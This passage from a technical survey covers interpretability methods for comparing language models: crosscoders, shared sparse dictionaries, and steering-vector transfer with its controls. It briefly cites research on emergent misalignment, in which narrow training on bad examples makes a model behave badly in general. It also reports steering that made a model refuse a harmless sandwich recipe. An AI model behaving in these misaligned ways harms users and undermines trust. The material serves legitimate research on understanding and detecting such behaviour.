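Real models come without a list of correct answers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a score that does not rely on the crosscoder's own alignment. They fit a linear map between the two models by the stitching method of Chen and colleagues, use it to carry a latent's decoder vector into the other model, and compare what the two vectors do:

1. They steer the source model with the original vector and the target model with the carried one, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?".
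2. Claude 4.1 Opus, a language model, rates how similar the two changes in behaviour are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). Its instructions are to ignore incoherent text and compare only the topic or behaviour.
3. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so 5 means that the effect did not transfer at all.

One study scored latents sampled from a DFC and a standard crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, keeping only those with a clear meaning and steering effect. For the standard crosscoder, it took the 500 latents per model with the most extreme relative norms. On Llama's side, these norms averaged only 0.89, below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require for an exclusive latent. Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated at 5, while far more of the standard crosscoder's latents scored 1. Shared latents scored almost the same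 under both designs.

The DFC's exclusive latents are therefore harder to transfer with a linear map. But a high score can also mean that the map failed. The Greek steering vector that Chen and colleagues transferred from the smaller Gemma model almost never worked in the larger one. Transfer alone would make Greek look exclusive to the smaller model, although the larger one has its own Greek vector that works.

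In one published example, a Llama latent for natural water features made Llama talk about floating islands. The vector carried over to Qwen made Qwen repeat sentences like "the user is the user", and the latent scored 5. Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so the carried vector must have missed it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula for carrying a vector may have contributed, because it adds the map's offset to the vector, which pulls all carried vectors towards one common direction. In three of the five published examples, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. The common direction could have caused this, or it could simply be how Qwen breaks down when steered too hard. The offset cannot have dominated every vector, since some latents did transfer and got low scores.

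### What the comparisons found

In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the exclusive parts contained several latents with a clear political meaning. The most prominent belonged to Qwen and affected how closely it followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally declined to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests, but it produced propaganda when steered along this latent and a more truthful answer when steered the other way. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending as a "debt trap". In Llama, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned balanced answers about the United States into assertions of its superiority.

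All of these had an exclusivity score of 5. For the CCP and American exceptionalism latents, the researchers also steered both models on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The weak effect in the other model is less informative than it seems, because a DFC has no vector for that model, so the researchers presumably used the same linear map as for the score.

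The other comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One GPT-OSS latent made the model say it was ChatGPT, and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Steering towards the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering away from it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the requested lyrics and passages, and its text became less coherent. The copyright latent was the only finding that Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected, since earlier work had already pointed to ideological differences. It is their best evidence that the method can reveal something new.

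They also found a CCP latent on DeepSeek's side and present it as a replication in a separate model. However, DeepSeek made this model by further training Qwen3-8B, so the two findings are not independent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken say plainly that most exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The numbers for the Llama and Qwen comparison show how much filtering the notable ones required:

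| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as possibly important | 251 | 351 |
| Named as relevant to differences between the models | 6 | 3 |
| Of these, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 |

Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and similar topics on which any assistant model has had safety training. Many came in pairs, such as one latent for hacking instructions in Qwen's part of the dictionary and another in Llama's, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. This looks like decoupling again, now encouraged by a dictionary that reserves thousands of latents for differences between the models.

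Even a perfect score of 5 doesn't show that a feature is missing from the other model. In a random sample of latents with that score, the features assigned only to Llama included hiking trails, severe winter weather and the word "into" in descriptions of change. Those assigned only to Qwen included leap years, the Django web framework and the phrase "building material", though Llama surely represents leap years too.

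### How often the named features came back

Training a crosscoder involves random choices, so another run can produce a different dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC three times with 5% exclusive parts, and once each with 3% and 1%. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three 5% runs and in four of all five runs. The main text of their paper gives the first count, the limitations section gives the second, and an appendix lists the features run by run.

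| Feature | 5% runs (of 3) | All DFC runs (of 5) | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 4 | No |
| "Debt trap" lending | 2 | 3 | No |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 2 | No |
| Taiwan | 2 | 2 | No |

Five other political features, among them the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea, appeared in only one run each.

Even these counts are somewhat generous, because latents are matched by their labels, which vary a lot. In one run, the latent counted as CCP alignment has a label about authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. In the 3% run, the closest label to American exceptionalism describes persuasive political rhetoric about American politics and achievements. The appendix doesn't report steering results for the repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the matched latents would have the same effects.

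The standard crosscoder also found a version of the CCP feature, with a label covering China, North Korea and similar governments. But it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so anyone who checked only the few hundred most one-sided latents would have missed it.

The appendix lists only latents from the exclusive parts, so a feature missing from a run's list may have no latent in that dictionary, or its latent may be among the 118,000 shared ones. In the latter case, the feature would be shared in one run and exclusive to one model in another, even though the two models are the same.

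### What a missing counterpart means

An exclusive latent is evidence that one dictionary, trained on one layer of each model and one collection of text, found no useful direction for the same pattern in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that the CCP latent does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept. They take it to imply only that Llama has no direct linear analogue of Qwen's direction. Their evidence does not establish even this narrower claim, because it shows only that one fitted map did not carry the vector to a direction that works in Llama. The Greek example shows that a working direction can exist even when a fitted map fails to find it.

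The CCP latent's automatic label describes the texts that activate it, which concern human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists, but the name "CCP alignment" comes from the effect of steering Qwen along the decoder vector. Llama certainly represents those topics too. So the models may differ less in whether they represent the concept than in what Qwen does once the concept is active, namely deflect or defend the government. A crosscoder trained on a single layer can't distinguish these possibilities.

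A better test would look for the feature directly in the other model. One could collect texts on which the exclusive latent is active and similar texts on which it is not, run Llama on both, and use the difference between its average activations on the two sets as a steering vector. If this vector makes Llama defend the Chinese government, the dictionary and the map both missed a direction that was there. If it has no effect, that is some evidence that Llama lacks the feature, although Llama might represent it at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a test.

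The test is much easier with a fine-tuned model and its base, because one can add the latent's vector to the base model without converting it. Kassem and colleagues use it to check whether the base model already had the behaviour in a form it did not normally express. They cite earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. That work found that the directions controlling this behaviour were already present in the base model, and fine-tuning only made them reliably active. The scaling test might not reveal this, because it measures how much of a direction the base model's activations contain on ordinary text. A direction that the base model rarely uses would look exclusive to the fine-tuned model even if steering along it worked in both.

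## Can one dictionary serve many models, including new ones?

Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models they want to compare. Comparing ten models would take 45 crosscoders, each needing its own labels. One alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on each model and look for corresponding latents afterwards. Another is to train a single dictionary for all the models, ideally one that researchers can extend to later models.

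### Matching separately trained SAEs

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) run two models on the same web text and record each SAE latent's activation at each token. They pair every latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate best with its own. The correlation requires activations at the same tokens, so they only compare models that share a tokenizer.

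Every latent gets a best partner this way, even if no good one exists. Lan and colleagues therefore discard three kinds of pairs: those mostly active on punctuation, spaces or padding, those whose five most activating tokens share no keyword, and those in which several latents share a partner. Between 10% and 30% of the pairs survive, typically about 20%. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the decoder directions of the surviving pairs have an SVCCA similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. But the filters raise the score by removing bad pairs, so 0.70 describes only the minority of latents with good partners.

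Many latents would lack a partner even if the two models were identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B only 30% were. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, so each SAE misses features that another training run would find.

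Ognev and colleagues measured how much of the mismatch between models comes from the random start of SAE training. The median correlation between best-matched latents was 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model and 0.45 for SAEs trained on different models. The random start therefore explains part of the mismatch, although the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs.

### Why a crosscoder needs all its models

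Training one dictionary for all models removes the need to match features between separate dictionaries. However, a crosscoder's encoder sums contributions from every model, so if four models contribute equally, using only one would activate a latent at a quarter of its normal strength.

Multiplying by four would fix this if the contributions were equal, but the crosscoder's loss doesn't require that. If the French latent gets nearly all of its strength from Llama, running only Gemma would leave it almost inactive, and a rule that keeps the strongest latents would pick others.

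Ognev and colleagues trained a crosscoder on four models and found that it explained 0.574 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs. For Gemma, it explained only 0.233, compared with 0.868. They don't separate joint from single-model encoding in this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from encoding without the other models' activations. Another likely cause is that each latent must have the same activation strength in all four models.

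### USAE and SPARC

Researchers working on images built shared dictionaries for several models before Ognev and colleagues did so for language models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) train their dictionary (USAE) by picking one model at random for each batch. Only that model's encoder produces the code, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activation from it. The dictionary is therefore trained to work from one model's activations at a time.

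Thasarathan and colleagues tested USAE on three vision models and found that only 23% to 38% of its latents closely matched a latent in a separate SAE for the same model. They suggest that joint training favours concepts that all the models represent. Some of the mismatch would presumably have appeared even without joint training, since separate SAEs don't match each other well either.

USAE aligns the encoders only indirectly, through the decoders they share, so two encoders may pick different latents for the same image. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) prevents this by adding up all the models' scores for each latent and keeping the latents with the highest totals. Every model then has the same active latents, but each keeps its own strengths for them. A second loss term trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

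To check whether a latent means the same thing in each model, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for USAE. Removing SPARC's second loss term lowered the overlap to 0.73, and selecting latents separately for each model lowered it to 0.26. Most of the measured agreement therefore came from selecting the latents jointly.

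### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, combines SPARC's joint choice with USAE's training on one model at a time. It has 32,768 latents and an encoder and decoder for each model. For each matched piece of text, a training step works as follows:

1. Each model's encoder scores all the latents, and negative scores become zero.
2. SharedSAE divides each model's list of scores by its length and adds up the lists.
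3. The 128 latents with the highest totals become the active latents for every model.
4. Each model's decoder reconstructs its activation from that model's original scores for the active latents.
5. Each model's code also has to reconstruct every other model's activation through the other model's decoder.

Half of the training steps use one randomly chosen model's scores instead of the totals in step 3, so that each encoder learns to work without the others.

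Step 2 prevents the model with the largest scores from dominating the choice. Suppose there are two models and three latents, and only one latent may be active.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's scores | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B's scores | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Sum of the raw scores | 4 | 303 | 400 |
| Sum after dividing by length | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The raw sum selects latent 3, which is inactive in model A. After the division, the sum selects latent 2 because its scores are fairly high in both models. Latent 2's strength is 3 in A and 300 in B. To reconstruct B's activation from A's code, SharedSAE multiplies A's strengths by the ratio of the two lengths, 500/5, which gives 300 for latent 2.

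With $N$ models, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(h_m, \hat h_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(h_{m'}, \hat h_{m \to m'}),$$

plus a small term that revives inactive latents. Here $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation, and $\hat h_{m \to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from model $m$'s code.

Ognev and colleagues removed these components one at a time in a smaller experiment. Without the second sum, the variance explained in other models fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while each model's own reconstruction barely changed. Without the steps in which one model chooses, Gemma's encoder used alone explained only 0.155 of Gemma's variance, down from 0.727.

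SharedSAE has about 478 million parameters, as many as four separate SAEs of the same size, so it doesn't make the dictionary smaller. It does reduce the labelling work, because researchers label one list of latents instead of four.

### How well it reconstructs four models

The main test used base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the fraction of variance explained.

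| Dictionary | Average | Gemma | Other models, from one model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | – |
| SharedSAE, joint choice | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.749 |
| SharedSAE, one model choosing | 0.803 | 0.821 | – |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.640 |
| SPARC, joint choice | 0.732 | 0.631 | 0.663 |
| SPARC, one model choosing | 0.613 | 0.251 | – |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | – |

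Sharing a dictionary lowers variance explained by about 0.03. The effect is smaller when the reconstruction replaces the activation inside the model. On a scale where 0 is the prediction loss with an average activation and 1 is the loss of the intact model, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and separate SAEs 0.963. USAE and SPARC may be at some disadvantage because Ognev and colleagues had to adapt both to language models.

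An earlier version of SharedSAE, trained for less time, also beat the best linear map between the models' activations. It explained 0.726 of the variance in the other models, compared with 0.610 for ridge regression, and did better on all twelve ordered pairs. But the comparison favored SharedSAE, which used the length of the target's scores at each token to set the scale, while the linear map used only the source's activation. The table's cross-model scores also rely on joint choice, where the target's activation helps determine which latents are active, and the comparison with the linear map presumably does too.

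In a cleaner test, Ognev and colleagues chose the latents using only one model's activation, reconstructed a second model's activation with the second model's decoder, and fixed the scale in advance for each pair. On the same measure from 0 to 1, the reconstructions scored 0.94 on average, close to the 0.95 to 0.97 from the second model's own code. One model's code carries most of what another model needs to predict text. They didn't test a linear map this way, so SharedSAE's advantage over linear maps is less certain.

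### Agreement that comes from the joint choice

A good measure of sharing should show whether a latent is strong in one model when it is strong in another. Ognev and colleagues correlate each latent's strengths across matched tokens, including tokens where it is inactive. But when the models choose latents jointly, each latent is available to every model at exactly the same tokens, which alone produces a high correlation.

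For example, suppose the joint choice activates a latent on two of ten tokens, with strengths 2 and 3 in A and 3 and 2 in B. The token with the stronger activation differs between the two models, but the eight shared zeros raise the correlation to 0.90.

Ognev and colleagues therefore measured the correlation again with latents selected separately for each model, and the ranking of the methods reversed. The table shows the median correlation over latents.

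| Dictionary | Joint choice | Each model choosing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |
| USAE | – | 0.00 |

SPARC's median of zero makes the models appear to disagree more than they do. At a typical token, the four models share 49 of their 128 chosen latents with SPARC, compared with 59 with SharedSAE. SPARC's encoder for Gemma uses only about 7,700 latents, while its encoder for OLMo uses about 31,000. Most of the latents counted in SPARC's median are rarely active, and the models disagree on them. On the latents that Gemma uses, the correlations with Gemma are 0.74 to 0.77.

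For a fairer comparison, Ognev and colleagues took the same number of frequently chosen latents from each dictionary. They counted how many of each latent's 50 strongest tokens two models shared. The medians were 33 for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for separate SAEs. SharedSAE still came first, though by a smaller margin than the zeros suggest.

Even when each model selects latents on its own, the measurements aren't independent of training, because SharedSAE's loss rewards selecting the same latents with proportional strengths, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. Their discussion of joint selection cites *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), whose evidence concerns a different problem. Across 16 models and 800 reasoning problems, the models' representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed. So models could activate the same latent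 because they process the same text, without using the latent in the same way afterwards.

### Do labels carry over?

The loss doesn't use labels, so checking whether they transfer is a more independent test. Ognev and colleagues had a language model write a description for each of 100 sampled latents, then scored how clearly each description distinguished the texts that activate the latent. Only 10.6% of description-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9, similar to the 4.1% to 10.2% for separate SAEs. Automatic labelling therefore fails for most latents with either kind of dictionary.

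Descriptions that passed in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across the four. That average includes the models where the description passed, so clarity in the other models was probably lower. In a second test, each latent got four labels, each written from one model's most activating texts. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of 90 latents, but Ognev and colleagues had chosen most of these latents because they were widely used and strongly correlated across models.

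A shared label is weaker evidence about how a latent affects the output. Ognev and colleagues also scored whether changing a latent affected the output in the way its description predicts. These scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46 across models, compared with about 0.9 for clarity scores. The researchers conclude that the models use the shared latents in partly different ways.

A dictionary built to be shared is also poorly suited to finding differences between models. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to a single model, but only 305 of them still did with 100,000 tokens. Many of the others had passed the usage threshold in other models or dropped below it in all of them. After further checks on the most suspicious cases, Ognev and colleagues found 24 latents that responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. Joint training favours shared latents here too,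 so this low count doesn't show that the models have almost no features of their own.

### Adding a new model

Researchers can add a new model without changing the existing dictionary or its labels. Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders, run the new model on the same text, and train a new encoder and decoder for it. Half of the training steps use the latents that the original models' encoders jointly select for each piece of text, and the other half use those that the new encoder selects alone.

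They first trained dictionaries on three of the four models and then added the fourth, which took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU. When its own encoder chose the active features, each added model reached about 97% to 98% of the variance explained by its separate SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a variant that needs less compute in three of every four blocks, also reached about 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no models in the original group, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B matched their own SAEs.

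When a new model chooses the latents, its encoder and decoder could in principle learn to behave like an ordinary SAE, so these figures alone don't show that it uses the existing latents as the original models do. Better evidence is that the latents chosen by the original models alone explained 94% to 96% as much variance as a separate SAE in the four held-out models, and 94% in Qwen3.5. The original models' choice of latents therefore gives the new decoder nearly all the information it needs about which features are present. When each model chose latents alone, the added models' latent strengths also correlated with the original models' at about 0.79, the same as when all four models trained together.

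Ognev and colleagues compared training a new encoder and decoder for Gemma with two simpler ways to attach it to a dictionary trained on the other three models. The first mapped Gemma's activations linearly into Qwen3's space, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and reached 69% of the variance explained by Gemma's own SAE. The second trained only a new decoder and reached 80%. Training both reached 98%.

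All of this evidence comes from small models, English text and one late layer per model. Ognev and colleagues have not tested whether a single dictionary still works for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which probably represent many features that a model with 1 billion parameters lacks. The dictionary also doesn't have exactly one latent per concept. For example, two latents detect the word "United".

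### A shared space without a dictionary

If the goal is only to reuse existing tools, the common space doesn't need to be sparse. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, learn a dense shared space from a few source models and give each model a linear encoder into the space and a linear decoder out of it. They then freeze the space and add a new model by fitting its own encoder and decoder on matched text, without labels.

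Going from model A to model B means applying A's encoder and then B's decoder, which together form a linear map whose rank can't exceed the width of the shared space. Connecting ten models directly takes 90 linear maps, one for each ordered pair, while the shared space needs 20, an encoder and a decoder for each model. An eleventh model adds 2 maps instead of 20.

Kim and colleagues report that five models could share probes, SAE features and a tool that describes activations in words, which other researchers had trained for a single model. They also passed activations from one model through the shared space into the upper layers of another, which produced predictions. But Ognev and colleagues point out that this work doesn't test how far the models share the space. A dense space also has no latents to label, so researchers still need a probe or an SAE from one of the models to find out what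 an activation represents.

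## How is a transfer scored, and against which controls?

Researchers usually judge a map or a shared dictionary by the fraction of variance it explains. This fraction weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the model relies on that direction. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1. A map that predicts the first coordinate perfectly and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance, even if the second coordinate determines whether the model refuses a request.

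### Variance explained and task accuracy

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found a similar gap between fit and behaviour. They used ridge regression to map attention keys and values, which a transformer stores for each token so that later tokens can use them, between models of the same family. For the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they report that the map explained 0.84 of the variance in the keys. With keys and values mapped from the small model, the large one kept 94% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. In the other direction, the small model kept only 37%. For a pair of Ministral models, the map also explained 0.84 of the variance in the keys, but each model kept 93% of its accuracy.

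Across twelve such transfers, variance explained had almost no relation to the accuracy kept on HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.20). Accuracy correlated more strongly (0.57) with how closely the target's attention output using mapped keys and values matched its output using the real ones, though with only twelve data points this falls just short of the usual significance threshold. Heo and colleagues conclude that errors do most harm in the directions that attention reads, whatever their total size. Poor generalization also contributed. For the pair that did worst on HellaSwag, the linear map scored well on the fitting text, but its variance explained on the test's own text was −3.2, which is worse than always predicting the average.

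Task accuracy is a more relevant measure, but results on a single task can mislead too. The Llama map that kept 94% on HellaSwag kept only 18% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Guessing also inflates the figures. The worst pair kept 42% of the target's accuracy on average over five tests, but only 11% once Heo and colleagues counted chance performance as zero.

### Transfer ratios

Sadeghi and Becker score each carried direction relative to the target's native one. Let $R$ be the chance that a probe scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, and $S$ the change in behaviour that a steering vector causes. The two transfer ratios are

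$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{R_{\text{carried}} - 0.5}{R_{\text{native}} - 0.5}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_{\text{carried}}}{S_{\text{native}}}.$$

The probe ratio subtracts 0.5 from both scores because a probe that guesses at random is right half the time. If the carried probe scores 0.84 and the native one 0.90, the ratio is $0.34/0.40 = 0.85$. Dividing the raw scores would give 0.93. If the carried steering vector has an effect of 6 and the native one an effect of 10, the steering ratio is 0.6. Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker chose to call a ratio of at least 0.8 strong sharing and one below 0.5 weak sharing, and they say these are just round numbers.

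For truthfulness, $S$ is the increase in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Both scores measure changes in a margin, so a vector can have a sizeable effect without changing the model's answer.

The two ratios are hard to compare because $R$ cannot exceed 1. Suppose a native probe scores 0.97 and the carried probe separates the two classes two thirds as well. Separation here is the distance between the classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, $R$ drops only to about 0.90, and the probe ratio is still about 0.85. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also compute the ratio of the separations. For scores of 0.84 and 0.90, this ratio is 0.78, while the probe ratio is 0.85.

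A ratio also becomes meaningless when the native direction barely works. Gemma's mean difference for sentiment is a poor probe, with $R = 0.63$, and some ratios relative to it exceed 2. Sadeghi and Becker omit the probe ratio when the native probe scores below 0.6, and the steering ratio when the native effect is not clearly different from zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar problem when vectors are moved between types of prompt cue within one model. On one dataset, steering had almost no effect on one small model even without transfer, so the weak results across cues there reflect how little there was to transfer rather than poor generalization.

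Cosine similarity with the native vector can miss a successful transfer. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, yet they had about 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment.

### The side-effect budget

A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the steering ratio means little unless both vectors push equally hard. Giving them the same length isn't enough, because some directions disturb the model more than others. Sadeghi and Becker instead scale every vector until it disturbs the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. They measure the disturbance as

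$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_v p_0(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)},$$

where $N$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences, $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities without and with steering. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if steering changes nothing. If only two tokens are possible and steering moves their probabilities from 50:50 to 60:40, it is 0.020. The budgets that Sadeghi and Becker use for truthfulness and sentiment lie between 0.0013 and 0.0028, comparable to a move from 50:50 to 53:47, so they compare the vectors under fairly gentle steering.

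The following made-up numbers show what can go wrong without a budget.

| Vector | Strength | Effect | Disturbance $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| Carried | 0.10 | 12 | 0.008 |
| Carried, at the budget | 0.05 | 6 | 0.002 |

At equal strength, the carried vector has 1.2 times the effect of the native one, but it disturbs unrelated predictions four times as much. For small pushes, this disturbance, $K$, grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength brings the carried vector within the budget. Its effect then falls to about 6, and the ratio to 0.6.

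Real directions differ in this way. Within a single model, Sadeghi and Becker could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the best probe directions as along the mean difference before reaching the same $K$. The differences between models are much larger. When the added vector was a tenth as long as the activation, it reached the disturbance limit in LLaMA and Qwen, but caused about 100 times as much disturbance in Gemma.

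The budget covers only the next token after neutral sentences. A vector could stay within it and still do more damage on the test questions or over a long answer. This happened in a variant where Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations towards the concept, using larger angles for activations that pointed further away from it. For some directions, the rotation was two to ten times stronger on the test texts than on the neutral sentences, so equal $K$ did not ensure equally strong steering on the test texts.

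*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) instead compares whole curves. It measures success at many steering strengths, takes the area under the curve over each vector's usable range, and divides the transferred vector's area by the native vector's.

### Controls

Even at a matched disturbance, a good ratio can have explanations other than a shared feature. Each control tests one of them.

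| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Native direction | A failure that only reflects a target that is hard to probe or steer |
| Random direction | An effect that any push of this size would have |
| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | An effect that does not depend on matching the right activations |
| Map fitted on neutral text | A map that learned the concept from the test's own examples |
| Test words that share no stem with the fitted ones | A map that only reproduces near-copies of words it has seen |
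| Rotation-only map | A result that depends on a flexible map that stretches some directions and shrinks others |
| Untrained models | A match that comes from the architecture or the input, not from learning |

**Random directions.** Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know". On questions where the models were wrong and unsure, the native vector raised the share of such answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same $K$ raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of the effect doesn't depend on the concept being steered.

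A random vector is a fair control only if it gets the same tuning as the vector being tested. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searches for the best layer, strength and position for each vector, including the random ones. On one benchmark, its language vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points, partly because the search also finds settings in which a random vector helps.

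*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) carries vectors between models with ridge regression and compares each one with a random direction, an orthogonal direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model, all of the same length. The paper counts an effect as specific if every control achieves less than half of it. This is lenient, since almost half of the effect could still be generic. The orthogonal direction adds little to the random one, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is already nearly orthogonal to the carried vector. The wrong-source direction is a harder test, since it is a real feature direction that has passed through a map.

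**Shuffled pairs.** *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives each word a vector, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and fits a rotation between two models' word vectors. The score is the correlation between the effects of the rotated vector and the target model's own vector on 2,499 other words. In late layers, it was 0.72 for the real rotation and no higher than zero for a rotation fitted on randomly matched words. This control would also expose a map whose offset pulls every vector towards one common direction, because the pull would remain after the pairs were shuffled.

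**Neutral text.** Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps on 12,800 unlabelled texts from Wikipedia, not on the labelled true and false answers that they use to find the truthfulness direction. A map fitted on those answers could learn to send one model's difference between the classes to the other's, even if the two directions have nothing in common on other text. Fitting on neutral text makes the maps less accurate on the concept texts, where they explain only 0.13 to 0.47 of the variance, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text. A weak steering result could therefore be due to a poor map. Sadeghi and Becker had decided to conclude that two models share neither the probe nor the steering direction only if the map fitted the concept texts nearly as well as neutral text. No pair met this condition, so the experiment could not have led to that conclusion.

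Neutral text can also contain the concept. Wikipedia, for example, includes true statements and positive words. The failed Greek vector suggests that a map needs some variation along a direction in its training data to learn where to send it.

The rotation between word vectors was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others that share no stem with them, so "dogs" cannot help with "dog", though "puppy" still can. For transfers between language models and image classifiers, the test was made stricter by also removing close relatives of the test classes, using WordNet, a database of word meanings.

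**Rotations and wrong laws.** Sadeghi and Becker used a rotation to find out why some probes failed. When they carried probes into Gemma by the steering law, the probe ratios fell to between −0.10 and 0.17. A rotation fitted on the same neutral text gave 0.57 to 0.90 for these pairs, so the failure came from using the forward matrix to carry a probe, not from the text. Carrying a steering vector by the probe law failed just as badly. Gemma's truthfulness vector had a steering ratio of −0.13 in LLaMA under the probe law, compared with 0.62 under the steering law.

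**Untrained models.** A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so two untrained networks may be partly related by a linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* scores how similarly two models arrange the same words, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Trained language models from different families averaged 0.78. With random layers but the trained output word vectors, they still scored 0.57, so most of the similarity did not depend on what the layers had learned.

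*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) similarly found that untrained vision networks shared dimensions with one another far more than chance would predict. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) moved probes between two visual styles within one encoder. The moved probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 and 0.53 in the trained encoder but at only 0.07 and 0.10 in untrained ones, so learning clearly mattered in that case. Sadeghi and Becker do not list untrained models among their controls, so it is unclear how close such models would come to their probe ratios.

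### Steering is unreliable even within one model

A steering vector fails on many inputs even in the model it was computed from, which limits what a transferred vector can achieve. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls an input anti-steerable if steering has the opposite of the intended effect on it. In many of its datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, and some behaviours could not be steered at all. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of inputs, depending on the kind of prompt used to make the vector.

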